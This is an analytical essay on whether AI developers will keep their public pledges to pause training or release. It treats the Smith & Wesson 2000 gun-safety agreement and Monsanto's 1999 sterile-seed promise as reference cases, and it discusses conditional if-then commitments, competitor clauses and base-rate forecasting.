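# Corporate product moratoria as a guide to whether AI developers will keep their pause pledges

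## What is a corporate product moratorium, and why compare an AI pause pledge with one?

Since late 2023, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised to stop training or releasing more capable systems if certain conditions arise. Governments in particular need to know how far they can rely on these promises. A legislature can leave some dangers to a developer's own judgement, at least for a while, if the developer will stop when it has said it will. If the developer probably won't, the legislature needs some other arrangement before those conditions arise.

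The oldest AI pause pledge is only about three years old, so the AI industry has little history of its own to judge by, but other industries have more. Seed companies in 1999, a gunmaker in 2000 and vendors of face recognition software in 2020 all promised to hold back something they could have sold. How those promises turned out is indirect evidence about whether AI developers will keep theirs.

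### Moratoria, bans, recalls and withdrawals

Lawyers use "moratorium" for an authorised delay in meeting an obligation, such as paying a debt. They also use it more loosely for any "suspension of activity", the second sense listed in FindLaw's *Moratorium*, a reprint of a Merriam-Webster law dictionary entry. USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* adds that the suspension lasts until some future event or until the underlying issue is resolved, so a company that declares a moratorium expects, at least officially, that it will end.

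A corporate product moratorium is a company's public promise to stop, or not to begin, selling or developing a product that it could lawfully sell or develop. It differs from a legal ban, under which a company stays out of the market because the law requires it to, and observers can learn nothing from its conduct about what it would do if it were free to choose. It also differs from a recall, in which the maker takes back units it has already sold, usually because they are defective, and often goes on selling a repaired version.

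Commercial withdrawal is harder to tell apart from a moratorium. A company that drops a product because it loses money has made no promise and can return to the market whenever it likes. But a company can also announce a moratorium on a product that was already selling badly, in which case it gives up little revenue. Anyone who counts past moratoria therefore has to check what each company gave up.

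### Three ways in which such promises differ

Restraint can be unilateral or collective. A company acts unilaterally when it holds back without any assurance that its rivals will too. Amazon did this in 2020 when it announced, in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, that it was barring police from using its face recognition software. Restraint is collective when most of an industry holds back together, by agreement or under a common code. Sixteen AI companies made a promise that was collective, at least in form, when they signed the same set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

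There are steps between these two. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain research whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are told of the failure and stop related work too, and nobody resumes until the model meets a safety threshold. In the weakest of the scheme's four versions, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, the developers agree among themselves to pause, and in the third, they share one auditor and all agree to stop if any model fails. The fourth is a legal duty, which falls outside the definition of a moratorium. The paper also notes that competing firms that agree to pause may violate antitrust law.

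Restraint can also be unconditional or conditional. Amazon's moratorium took effect at once and was to run for a year, whatever happened. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if a stated event, the trigger, occurs. Until then the company gives nothing up. The Seoul signatories made a conditional pledge. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that they undertook not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. A condition for starting restraint is easy to confuse with a condition for ending it, such as the one Microsoft set. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2020 that he had no plans to sell face recognition to police until there was a national law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.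 Microsoft was already holding back, and the law would have ended its restraint.

The last difference is between a promise to pause in the future and a pause already under way. The Seoul pledge was the first kind on the day the companies signed it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the second kind on 30 November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

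The rate at which companies keep conditional pledges should be calculated only from cases in which the condition was met. Suppose that ten companies make such pledges, the condition is met for two of them, and one of those two stops as promised while the other carries on. Nine of the ten pledges are unbroken, but eight of those were never tested. The rate relevant to someone relying on the next pledge is therefore 50 per cent, though two cases are too few to make that estimate reliable.

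### What an AI developer promises when it promises to pause

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers build one in stages. The first and most compute-intensive is pretraining, which can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, summarised in The Decoder's 2024 article *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The developer then fine-tunes the model, partly by having people score its answers, and has it tested for safety inside and outside the company. Delaying pretraining therefore tends to delay every later stage, whereas a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales but can keep training its successor.

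A pause pledge is an AI developer's promise to stop training or releasing more capable models under certain conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if those protections aren't ready in time.

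The Carnegie Endowment paper works through one example in detail. The trigger, which the paper calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. One possible definition, given in the notes, is that the model would give a college-educated person with no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 per cent chance of success. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. According to the paper, this probably means pausing further development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

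The direct way to test whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to have volunteers build and release a weapon, so nobody will do it. Developers use easier tests instead, such as written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but a good result is less informative, because the model may have memorised similar questions or may fail at the harder parts of the real task. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

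A finding usually triggers a pause pledge, and it is often the developer's own, which makes it harder for outsiders to check than the end date of Amazon's one-year moratorium. The same problem arises when a pause is due to end. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, objected that Anthropic alone decides when that work is ready. That is one blogger's opinion, but the objection does not depend on suspecting Anthropic of bad faith.

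Some pledges are vaguer still. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Taken literally, this is also a conditional pledge, but its trigger is a change of mind among the people who run the company, which outsiders can't directly observe. Amodei recommends "pacing" instead. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), explained that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators should confirm that they have, but that training need not halt.

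### Why competition puts a pledge under strain

A company that pauses alone can lose customers to its rivals, while everyone, including those rivals, shares any safety benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each outcome has a score for how good it is for each of two developers, with the danger to the world already taken into account. If both continue, each gets 2. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

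Many people in the AI industry think competition discourages any company from pausing alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement's key sentence was about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quoted one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company reasoned that a laboratory that halts by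 itself falls behind technically and commercially, and does not achieve its wider safety aims either.

These people feel the pressure first-hand, so their testimony deserves weight. But their view would also excuse the companies they work for, since a developer that cannot stop alone can hardly be blamed for continuing. The small gaps between developers give their view some independent support. WPXI reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

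Amodei himself thinks the puzzle leaves out the benefits of a good reputation. A company known for a responsible practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, he argues, and its rivals then copy the practice so as not to lose them. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a developer that stops alone gets more than 0, and a large enough reward would remove the temptation to continue. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". It seems plausible that a good reputation would make up for a safety practice that requires little sacrifice, but much less clear that it would make up for months of lost progress.

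A developer can also protect itself in the wording of the pledge. A Carnegie Endowment paper discusses an "escape clause" that lets a company drop its commitments if somebody who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. A term that lets a developer relax its safeguards or continue if a rival goes ahead without them is called a competitor clause. Such a clause makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also lets the developer go on training without breaking its word, which is little help to a government that was counting on a pause. The paper doubts that voluntary promises will hold in the long run against "large commercial opportunities" and calls for regulation to replace them.

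### Forecasting from similar cases

The arguments so far rest on incentives, and such arguments can make almost any outcome look inevitable. Another approach is to look at what companies did in comparable positions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind this approach after finding that people who judge a plan by its own details tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks. The forecaster first picks a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help forecast it. The forecaster then counts how often the outcome of interest occurred in that class to get the base rate, and finally adjusts that rate for known differences in the new case.

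Most of the difficulty is in the first step, choosing which past cases to count. Suppose a toy company promises not to sell dolls that record children's voices, and an investor wants to know how likely the promise is to last three years. The investor finds 20 earlier promises by companies to hold back a product, 12 of which lasted three years, giving a base rate of 60 per cent. But in 8 of the 20 cases rivals kept selling the product, and only 2 of those 8 promises (25 per cent) lasted. In 3 of the 8 the product was also the company's main source of income, and none of those promises lasted.

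| Invented reference class | Promises | Lasted three years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All promises to hold back a product | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Rivals went on selling | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Rivals went on selling, and it was the main product | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The toy company belongs to all three classes if its rivals sell recording dolls and dolls are most of its business. The narrowest class resembles it most but has only three cases. Even if such promises had a 30 per cent chance of lasting, three in a row would fail about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.34). The investor might reasonably start from 25 per cent, go down somewhat because dolls are the main product, and go up again if the company has signed a contract with a heavy penalty. There is no formula for the size of these adjustments, but starting from 25 per cent means that anyone who departs from it has to give a reason and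 say how much difference it makes.

People often choose reference classes when they argue about AI, mostly without saying so. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites two cases. The first is the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep early work on DNA technologies from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. The second is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A reader who thinks of AI developers as scientists will find the first case encouraging, but the article leans towards the second because "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Boeing, however, had not promised to keep an aircraft off the market. Corporate product moratoria are closer to the AI case than either example, because in each one a business with a product to sell publicly said it would not sell it.

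The comparison raises two questions. The first is how long such restraint lasts, which is hard to work out, partly because some moratoria are still running and only their minimum length is known. The second is whether the record applies to AI developers, whose pledges are mostly conditional and concern the product their whole business depends on. The developers also often judge for themselves whether the conditions have been met.

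## How did the Smith and Wesson agreement of 2000 come apart?

On 17 March 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest gunmaker in the United States, signed an agreement with the federal government, two states and a group of cities and counties. It promised to make its guns safer and to control how shops sold them. By August 2001 the federal government was not trying to enforce the agreement.

### A settlement under threat

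American cities began suing gunmakers in October 1998, when New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson for selling guns without locks. The cities were copying the states that had sued the tobacco companies, according to Smoking Gun's chronology, *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. Smith & Wesson soon faced more than 30 suits. In December 1999 Andrew Cuomo, who ran the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), threatened another on behalf of the country's roughly 3,200 public housing authorities.

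Cuomo's staff then approached five manufacturers about a deal. Only Ed Shultz, the chief executive of Smith & Wesson, agreed to negotiate, and he insisted on secrecy. Glock, a rival, joined the talks in February 2000 and left in early March. *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* (Kopel, 2000) reports Smith & Wesson's claim that legal fees would have put it out of business within a year. Kopel, a gun-rights advocate at a free-market think tank, replied that other gunmakers were under equal pressure and had not given in.

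The agreement (reproduced in Law Insider, 2000) required the company to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and to build a lock into every gun within 24 months. It also had to spend 2 per cent of its firearms revenue on "smart gun" technology, which allows only authorised people to fire a weapon, and put that technology into all new designs within 36 months. Designs already in production were exempt unless the eight largest sellers all agreed to adopt the technology. Pistols designed after 1 January 2000 could not accept the older magazines that held more than 10 rounds, and neither the company nor its dealers could sell magazines of that size.

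Dealers who wanted to stock Smith & Wesson guns had to agree in writing to a code of conduct. They could sell only to customers who had passed a safety course or exam. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home and had to wait 14 days for the others. Dealers could not sell at a gun show unless every seller there ran background checks, and they could not sell semi-automatic assault weapons at all. A five-member oversight commission could order the company to cut off a dealer who broke the code.

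In return, the cities and counties that signed dropped their suits for good, and all the governments promised not to bring similar ones. The Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement* listed 11 cities and counties, about a third of those suing, and the rest could continue their suits. According to NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000), a hostile account from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), Cuomo and the mayors of Atlanta, Detroit and Miami also promised, the day after the agreement, to buy only the company's guns.

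The agreement was more a legal settlement and a code of conduct than a halt to a product. Colt's suspensions of civilian rifle sales fit the definition of a moratorium better. Smith & Wesson came closest to one by promising not to sell large magazines and not to launch new designs without smart-gun technology. Even the magazine promise required little of it at the time. The White House's *Clinton Administration Reaches Historic Agreement with Smith and Wesson* (2000) acknowledged that federal law had prohibited the manufacture of such magazines since 1994. The case still belongs in the reference class, though as a borderline case, because a manufacturer publicly accepted limits on lawful sales that its rivals did not.

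### The April clarification

Less than four weeks after signing, Smith & Wesson published an annotated version of the agreement with its own interpretation of each term. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group that had expected more, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) because it mostly codified what the company already did. Smith & Wesson had been supplying locks with all its handguns, its existing models met the new standards for size and quality, and it was already working on smart guns. A company spokesman, Ken Jorgensen, had told the press that the agreement "doesn't change a lot of things in terms of how we do business" but would save a lot in legal costs.

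Kopel opposed the agreement for the opposite reason, but after reviewing the government's summary term by term, he reached much the same view of the design standards as the Violence Policy Center. He noted, for instance, that no American handgun maker sold guns that failed the drop test. Since he and the Center disagreed about almost everything else, their shared view is good evidence that the company gave up little in the design of its guns.

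Kopel pointed out that most states did not require background checks for private sales, so the agreement's code for authorised dealers would shut them out of most gun shows. The code would also let one manufacturer decide which of its competitors' products a shop could stock. He predicted that some dealers would stop selling Smith and Wesson guns.

The clarification seems to have been aimed at this fear. Smith & Wesson said that the rules on gun shows, secure storage and customer training applied only to its own products. Where the agreement required an adult to accompany anyone under 18 near the guns, a shop could comply by putting up a sign, which the company would supply. This is an example of narrowing, a change of wording that reduces what a pledge covers without withdrawing it. A separate settlement with the city of Boston, also reproduced by Law Insider, put the narrower reading into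 a contract. It limited the dealers' duties to Smith & Wesson firearms and required only "best efforts" to fit smart-gun technology within 36 months.

### From boycott to sale

Customers had been angry for weeks before the company explained itself. The NRA condemned the agreement on 20 March, three days after the signing. That evening an e-mail began to circulate urging gun owners to buy nothing from Smith & Wesson for the rest of 2000 and 2001, so that the company would not survive to carry out the deal. Quartz, which reprinted the e-mail, also reported that callers threatened to kill Shultz. The e-mail claimed that civilians provided two-thirds of the company's business. If so, the promised government purchases could not easily have replaced that business.

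The e-mail also named Glock pistols and Taurus revolvers as guns to buy instead. Glock briefly considered signing the agreement, partly because it might otherwise lose police contracts, but it refused on 21 March, and no other manufacturer joined.

Dealers objected mainly to the conditions on their own sales. Barrett (2000) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on 24 March that many might drop Smith & Wesson if they had to wait for a background check to finish, however long that took, before selling any gun in the shop. It is unclear how many did, but the company's accounts suggest that the trade cut its orders sharply. One major customer, probably a distributor, provided about 17 per cent of sales in the year to April 2000 and 11 per cent of a much smaller total the next year, which implies that its purchases fell from roughly $19 million to $8 million.

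Total sales fell by 37 per cent between those two years, from $112.0 million to $70.7 million, according to audited accounts that Saf-T-Hammer (2001), the company's next owner, filed with the American securities regulator. The earlier financial year ended only six weeks after the signing, so the comparison covers the boycott fairly well. American sales fell by 42 per cent, while foreign sales fell by only 8 per cent. A boycott by American gun owners would produce that pattern. A general slump in the American gun market would too, but the company's critics were openly organising a boycott.

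The net loss for the year to April 2001 was $57.6 million. About half of that was a $29 million reduction in the book value of goodwill, an accounting charge that used no cash. But gross profit, the amount left after the cost of making the goods, also fell by three-quarters, to $7.5 million.

Shultz had left his post by September 2000, according to Smoking Gun, and Quartz reported that his employer moved him to another division. In October, Smith and Wesson laid off 125 people, about 15 per cent of its staff.

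Tomkins, the British conglomerate that owned Smith & Wesson, wanted to sell the company. It announced this in January 2001, but the buyer's adviser told the Orange County Business Journal that the deal followed nine months of negotiations, which puts their start at about August 2000. Even earlier, on 20 March 2000, when the boycott had hardly begun, NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000) said that Tomkins had already made its wish to sell widely known.

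On 11 May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona firm that made gun locks. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for the company in 1987, according to Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The two prices are not quite comparable, because Smith & Wesson still owed Tomkins $30 million after the sale. Even so, Tomkins estimated that the sale would leave it about £23 million worse off in cash, after allowing for the money that stayed with the gunmaker, according to its announcement in The Auto Channel's *Tomkins Disposes of Smith & Wesson* (2001).

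The boycott does not explain the whole fall in price, because the buyer also took on the remaining lawsuits, with no protection from Tomkins. The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) attributed the low price to both the lawsuits and the boycott. The fall in sales is therefore the better measure of how customers reacted.

### An agreement that nobody enforced

The agreement's terms were much stronger than those of an ordinary corporate promise. HUD's official summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, described it as "enforceable as a court order and as a contract". The agreement had no end date and no clause releasing the company if its rivals didn't sign.

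George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with the NRA's support. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* recounts that later that year, Smith & Wesson officials and a HUD official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agreement was considered non-binding. "HUD is not enforcing it", the HUD official said. "Non-binding" is hard to reconcile with the agreement's wording, but the disagreement made no practical difference because nobody was willing to go to court.

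The agreement lapsed in practice, apparently without being formally rescinded. Smoking Gun records that it was never enforced and that the Bush administration backed away from it, and the NRA wrote that the administration had "abandoned" it. Neither mentions any document that cancelled it.

Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report for the year to April 2002, shows that the company was still developing a smart gun, as it had agreed to, but largely with public money. It spent about $1.9 million on research into new products and recovered $1.3 million of that from federal grants for smart guns. It had promised to put 2 per cent of its firearms revenue into the work, which would have been about $1.2 million. Even if all of the remaining $0.6 million went on smart guns, the company contributed only about half of what it had promised.

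Smith and Wesson later broke with the agreement more openly. According to HuffPost, it introduced a new line of high-capacity pistols and its first assault-style rifle. Quartz dates the rifle to 2006. By 2010 it was selling more than 100,000 such rifles a year, and in 2012 the NRA honoured it as a major donor.

The length of the restraint therefore depends on which event counts as the end.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Time since signature |
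|---|---|---|
| New administration takes office | 20 January 2001 | 10 months |
| Tomkins sells the company | 11 May 2001 | 14 months |
| Press reports that the administration has backed away | 1 August 2001 | 16½ months |
| Company launches its assault-style rifle | 2006 | About 6 years |

The best estimate is that the agreement held for about 16 months. Neither the change of administration nor the sale of the company ended it by itself, but by August 2001 the company and the main federal department involved were both treating it as no longer binding. An estimate of six years would be far too long, because the fact that the company released no rifle in that time does not show that the agreement was the reason.

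The figure of sixteen months also makes the agreement look stronger than it was, because its hardest deadlines came later. The company did not have to build locks into its guns until March 2002 or put smart-gun technology into new designs until March 2003, so its willingness to meet those two terms was never tested while anyone might have enforced them.

In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which gave gunmakers broad protection from lawsuits nationwide. By 2000, 13 states had already acted to stop cities from suing. The agreement collapsed four years before the Act, so the Act doesn't explain the collapse. But it made a second agreement of this kind much less likely, because cities and federal officials could no longer bring most of the lawsuits they might have offered to drop.

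### Which cause would have been enough?

Customers did the earliest damage by boycotting the company. Shultz had left and the layoffs had begun before the election of November 2000, so the change of president cannot explain Smith & Wesson's decline. But the boycott did not release the company from its contract. Jon Cowan, Cuomo's former chief of staff, told HuffPost that a Democratic administration under Al Gore would have enforced the agreement "actively and aggressively". Cowan had worked on the agreement and had reason to blame its opponents, but if he was right, the company would have had to renegotiate or go on losing customers until it failed. The boycott alone might well have ended the company and the agreement with it, but the agreement actually ended in a different way.

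The loss of the political sponsor is more likely to have been enough on its own to end the agreement. Smith & Wesson had signed to escape lawsuits, so a government that no longer wanted to sue had little leverage over it. The company would probably have kept the design standards it already met and dropped the dealer code. But New York, Connecticut and the cities had also signed, and together they could appoint three of the five members of the oversight commission. In principle, they could have tried to enforce the agreement without federal help. They do not appear to have done so, perhaps because they saw little to gain from pursuing a company that was already close to ruin. If so, the boycott also helped to end enforcement.

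Tomkins's sale of Smith & Wesson replaced the people who had made the promise. The new president, Bob Scott, had left the company in 1999, before the negotiations began. The change of owner alone would almost certainly not have been enough to end the agreement, because Tomkins sold shares, and a company normally remains bound by its contracts when its shares change hands. The buyer also had no obvious objection to safer guns, since its own business was gun locks.

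These causes were also connected through the other manufacturers. Buyers could easily punish Smith & Wesson because they could buy a similar gun from somebody else. The agreement allowed rivals to join but made no provision for their refusal. Once the participating companies together made half of American handgun sales, Smith & Wesson would also have to match any stricter terms that rivals accepted. Cuomo wrote in his 2014 memoir that the other manufacturers stopped negotiating because they expected a Bush presidency to give them immunity from the cities' suits. He paraphrased their attitude as "We can wait this out." This explanation is convenient for Cuomo, since it blames the election rather than the terms he negotiated, but it fits the behaviour of an industry that was already winning immunity state by state. If he is right, the prospect of losing the sponsor began to undermine the agreement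 months before the election, because it left Smith & Wesson to face the boycott alone.

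## Did Monsanto's pledge keep sterile seeds off the market?

Five months before Smith & Wesson signed its agreement, the American seed and chemical company Monsanto promised not to sell crops engineered to produce sterile seed. No company appears to have sold any since, so the promise looks far more successful than Smith & Wesson's. But something else may have kept sterile seed off the market, because companies that had made no promise did not sell it either.

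### How genetic seed sterilisation works

Cotton, soybeans and wheat breed true, so a farmer can replant part of the harvest and get nearly the same crop. The campaign group RAFI (1998) cited estimates that farmers planted saved seed in 20 to 30 per cent of soybean fields in the American Midwest. A company that has spent years adding a gene for insect resistance to a plant may therefore sell the seed to each farmer only once.

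In March 1998, Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to prevent this. An article from the International Cotton Advisory Committee (ICAC 1999) described it as a three-gene system that makes a plant produce a toxin that kills its own seeds.

The hard part is timing, because the company must grow several generations of fertile seed to build up its stock, then sell seed that grows into a normal crop with a sterile harvest. In the patented design, the toxin gene can work only late in a seed's development, and only after a piece of DNA that blocks it has been removed. A second gene makes an enzyme that can cut out the block, and a third makes a protein that keeps the enzyme gene switched off. As long as that protein is active, the block stays in place and every generation is fertile. Shortly before sale, the company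 soaks the seed in a chemical (the antibiotic tetracycline, in the original version) that disables the protein, so the enzyme is made and cuts out the block. The farmer's plants still grow normally because the toxin appears only when their own seeds are nearly mature. The farmer can sell the cotton, but those seeds will not germinate.

In its *Form 10-K* (2000), an annual report to the American securities regulator, Delta and Pine Land explained that sterile seeds would make unauthorised replanting pointless. It also hoped to open large markets abroad for crops whose seed farmers then saved.

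Sterile seed is one type of genetic use restriction technology. Another type, the trait switch, leaves the seed fertile and turns off only the added gene in the next generation. A farmer can replant the seed but gets a crop without, for example, the added insect resistance. Monsanto promised to give up sterile seed but kept open the option of using trait switches.

### The letters of 1999

After Monsanto announced in May 1998 that it would buy Delta and Pine Land, it became the main target of the campaign against sterile seed, which RAFI nicknamed "Terminator". In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, urged Monsanto's board to abandon the technology. According to *Monsanto drops the terminator*, he was concerned about the estimated 80 per cent of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America who depended on saved seed.

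Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chairman and chief executive, replied publicly on 4 October. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shapiro, 1999), he made "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". He set no end date, no conditions and no exceptions for any crop. He also set no penalty for breaking the promise and did not promise to stop research.

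Shapiro acknowledged that Monsanto was giving up little. He wrote that the company did "not yet own any sterile seed technology" and called the usefulness of such technology speculative. Delta and Pine Land's version was at least five years from a possible sale and might never work commercially. RAFI's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) reported that Monsanto had its own related patent, published in 1997, but likewise attributed the prototype to Delta and Pine Land and the government.

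Monsanto did hold patents on switches that would leave seed fertile. Shapiro wrote that the company was not investing in them but did not rule out using them later. He renewed a weaker promise for these switches, first made in April 1999, that Monsanto would not decide to sell any such technology until a full public discussion had finished and the company had responded to people's concerns. He did not say who would judge when the discussion was over.

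Monsanto had good commercial reasons to write the letter, since it was in effect giving up a speculative product to protect an existing one. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, noted that the technology's commercial potential was uncertain while Monsanto's image and share price were suffering. Kaiser (1999), in *No terminator gene*, reported that analysts thought the company wise to back away, given the fierce opposition in Europe to the modified seeds it was already selling.

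AstraZeneca, a British company, had made a similar promise in June 1999. RAFI reported that the company wrote to the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, that it would not commercialise seed sterility. AstraZeneca gave up even less than Monsanto, since Singh quoted its research director as writing that year that the company's own project "was stopped in 1992". However, RAFI's *Terminator on Trial* (2000) attributed a new sterile-seed patent in February 1999 to ExSeed Genetics, an American firm in which AstraZeneca owned a minority stake.

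Both companies soon merged with others. In December 1999 AstraZeneca and Novartis announced that they would combine their seed and farm chemical businesses to form Syngenta. RAFI asked whether the promise would carry over, and AstraZeneca answered that nobody could consider the question until the merger was complete. Monsanto merged with a drug company in March 2000 and took the name Pharmacia. According to a footnote in Delta and Pine Land's *Form 10-K* (2006), Pharmacia set up a new subsidiary, also called Monsanto, and spun it off in 2002, and Pfizer acquired Pharmacia in 2003. Strictly speaking, the company whose chairman signed the letter is now part of Pfizer. The new Monsanto kept treating the promise as its own, although no contract obliged it to.

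### How "in food crops" crept in

Monsanto's *2005 Pledge Report*, a statement of its public commitments, described the 1999 promise as one not to commercialise sterile-seed technologies "in food crops". The words "in food crops" were new, and campaigners read them as allowing sterile seeds for cotton, tobacco and grass. According to Greenpeace (2006), the revised text also did not rule out "the potential development and use of one of these technologies". Monsanto presented the narrower promise as if it were the original, whereas Smith & Wesson had narrowed its agreement openly.

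Campaigners publicised the change in February 2006, a month before a meeting of the biodiversity convention in Brazil. ETC Group's *Monsanto May Commercialize Terminator* (2006) announced that more than 300 organisations supported a global ban. (ETC Group is the name that RAFI adopted in 2001.)

Monsanto's correspondence with the campaigners, published by ETC Group (2006), shows that the company retreated within a week. On 22 February its British office denied that anything had changed. It quoted a line in Shapiro's letter about not ruling out the future use of "these technologies", but Shapiro was referring to switches that leave seed fertile, so the quotation did not help the company's case. Two days later the same office confirmed that the promise covered all crops. On 27 February Diane Herndon, the director of public policy, apologised for the added words and reaffirmed, without qualification,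 Monsanto's commitment not to use methods that produce sterile seed.

Herndon said the report was meant to distinguish sterile seed from trait switches, which the company was still studying. That may well be true, but "in food crops" distinguishes between crops, not technologies. Monsanto's position was also less detached than its British office suggested. The campaigners pointed out that one of its employees, Roger Krueger, had co-written a 2003 seed industry paper that praised the technology's potential benefits for farmers.

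It is unclear whether Monsanto ever properly corrected the text. Greenpeace added a note on 2 March 2006 that the company had restored the original wording. But in August, ETC Group complained in *Monsanto Announces Takeover of Delta & Pine Land and Terminator Seed Technology* (2006) that the narrower wording was still there. ETC Group quoted a Monsanto spokeswoman who denied any intention to use sterile seed but stood by the 2005 promise about food crops. Perhaps the company had changed its website and left the printed report online. A later Monsanto statement, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, still described the 1999 commitment as one about food crops. The campaign won a clear assurance from a senior official but apparently no lasting change to the text. Anyone measuring how long the promise lasted must decide whether the narrowing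 ended it.

The pledge's wording mattered more once Monsanto tried again to buy Delta and Pine Land, whose main product was cotton seed. The companies signed a merger agreement on 14 August 2006. On 31 May 2007 the government agreed to allow the merger if Monsanto sold its existing cotton seed business, Stoneville, and other assets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in $1.5 Billion Merger* (2007). Monsanto completed the purchase in June and acquired the technology that Shapiro had already renounced. ETC Group wanted Monsanto to close the research programme and abandon the patents, but Shapiro had not promised to do either.

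Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, and it is unclear whether Bayer considers itself bound by Monsanto's promise. Monsanto made the promise in a 1999 open letter, which would probably give nobody a legal claim against Bayer.

### The company that promised nothing

Delta and Pine Land is the best test of whether the pledge worked. Between the collapse of its first merger with Monsanto in 1999 and the second merger in 2007, it was free to sell sterile seed and openly wanted to. "We're moving ahead to commercialize it," the company said, according to RAFI. In July 2001 it signed an agreement with the Department of Agriculture that gave it the exclusive right to market the technology. ETC Group (2001) described it as the only company to have announced that it intended to commercialize sterile seed.

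Yet the company never had a product to sell. In its annual reports for the years to August 2000 and August 2006, it estimated that the technology was "several years" from the market. According to ETC Group, by the time of the second report the company claimed to have cotton and tobacco plants with the sterility genes growing in greenhouses.

This slow progress was normal. Developing a cotton trait and breeding it into commercial varieties typically takes eight to twelve years and costs more than $100 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2007). Counting from the March 1998 patent, sterile cotton would have been ready between 2006 and 2010, and it could easily have taken longer because it relied on three interacting genes. We would therefore expect no sterile seed before 2006 even if Shapiro had never written his letter.

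Monsanto's promise might still have slowed Delta and Pine Land down. The company planned to license the technology widely, and some of its most important potential customers had publicly renounced sterile seed. It also lacked Monsanto's resources. Outside investors' shares in it were worth about $534 million in October 2000, so a $100 million development programme would have been hard for it to fund. But Monsanto might have dropped the first merger and avoided the technology even without a public promise, since the opposition would have been just as strong.

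### What else stood in the way

In May 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of genetic use restriction technologies until scientific data could justify them. The text published by the convention also advised against approving commercial use before further assessment. According to the World Rainforest Movement, members reaffirmed the recommendation in 2002 and again in March 2006, when Canada and New Zealand tried to undo it.

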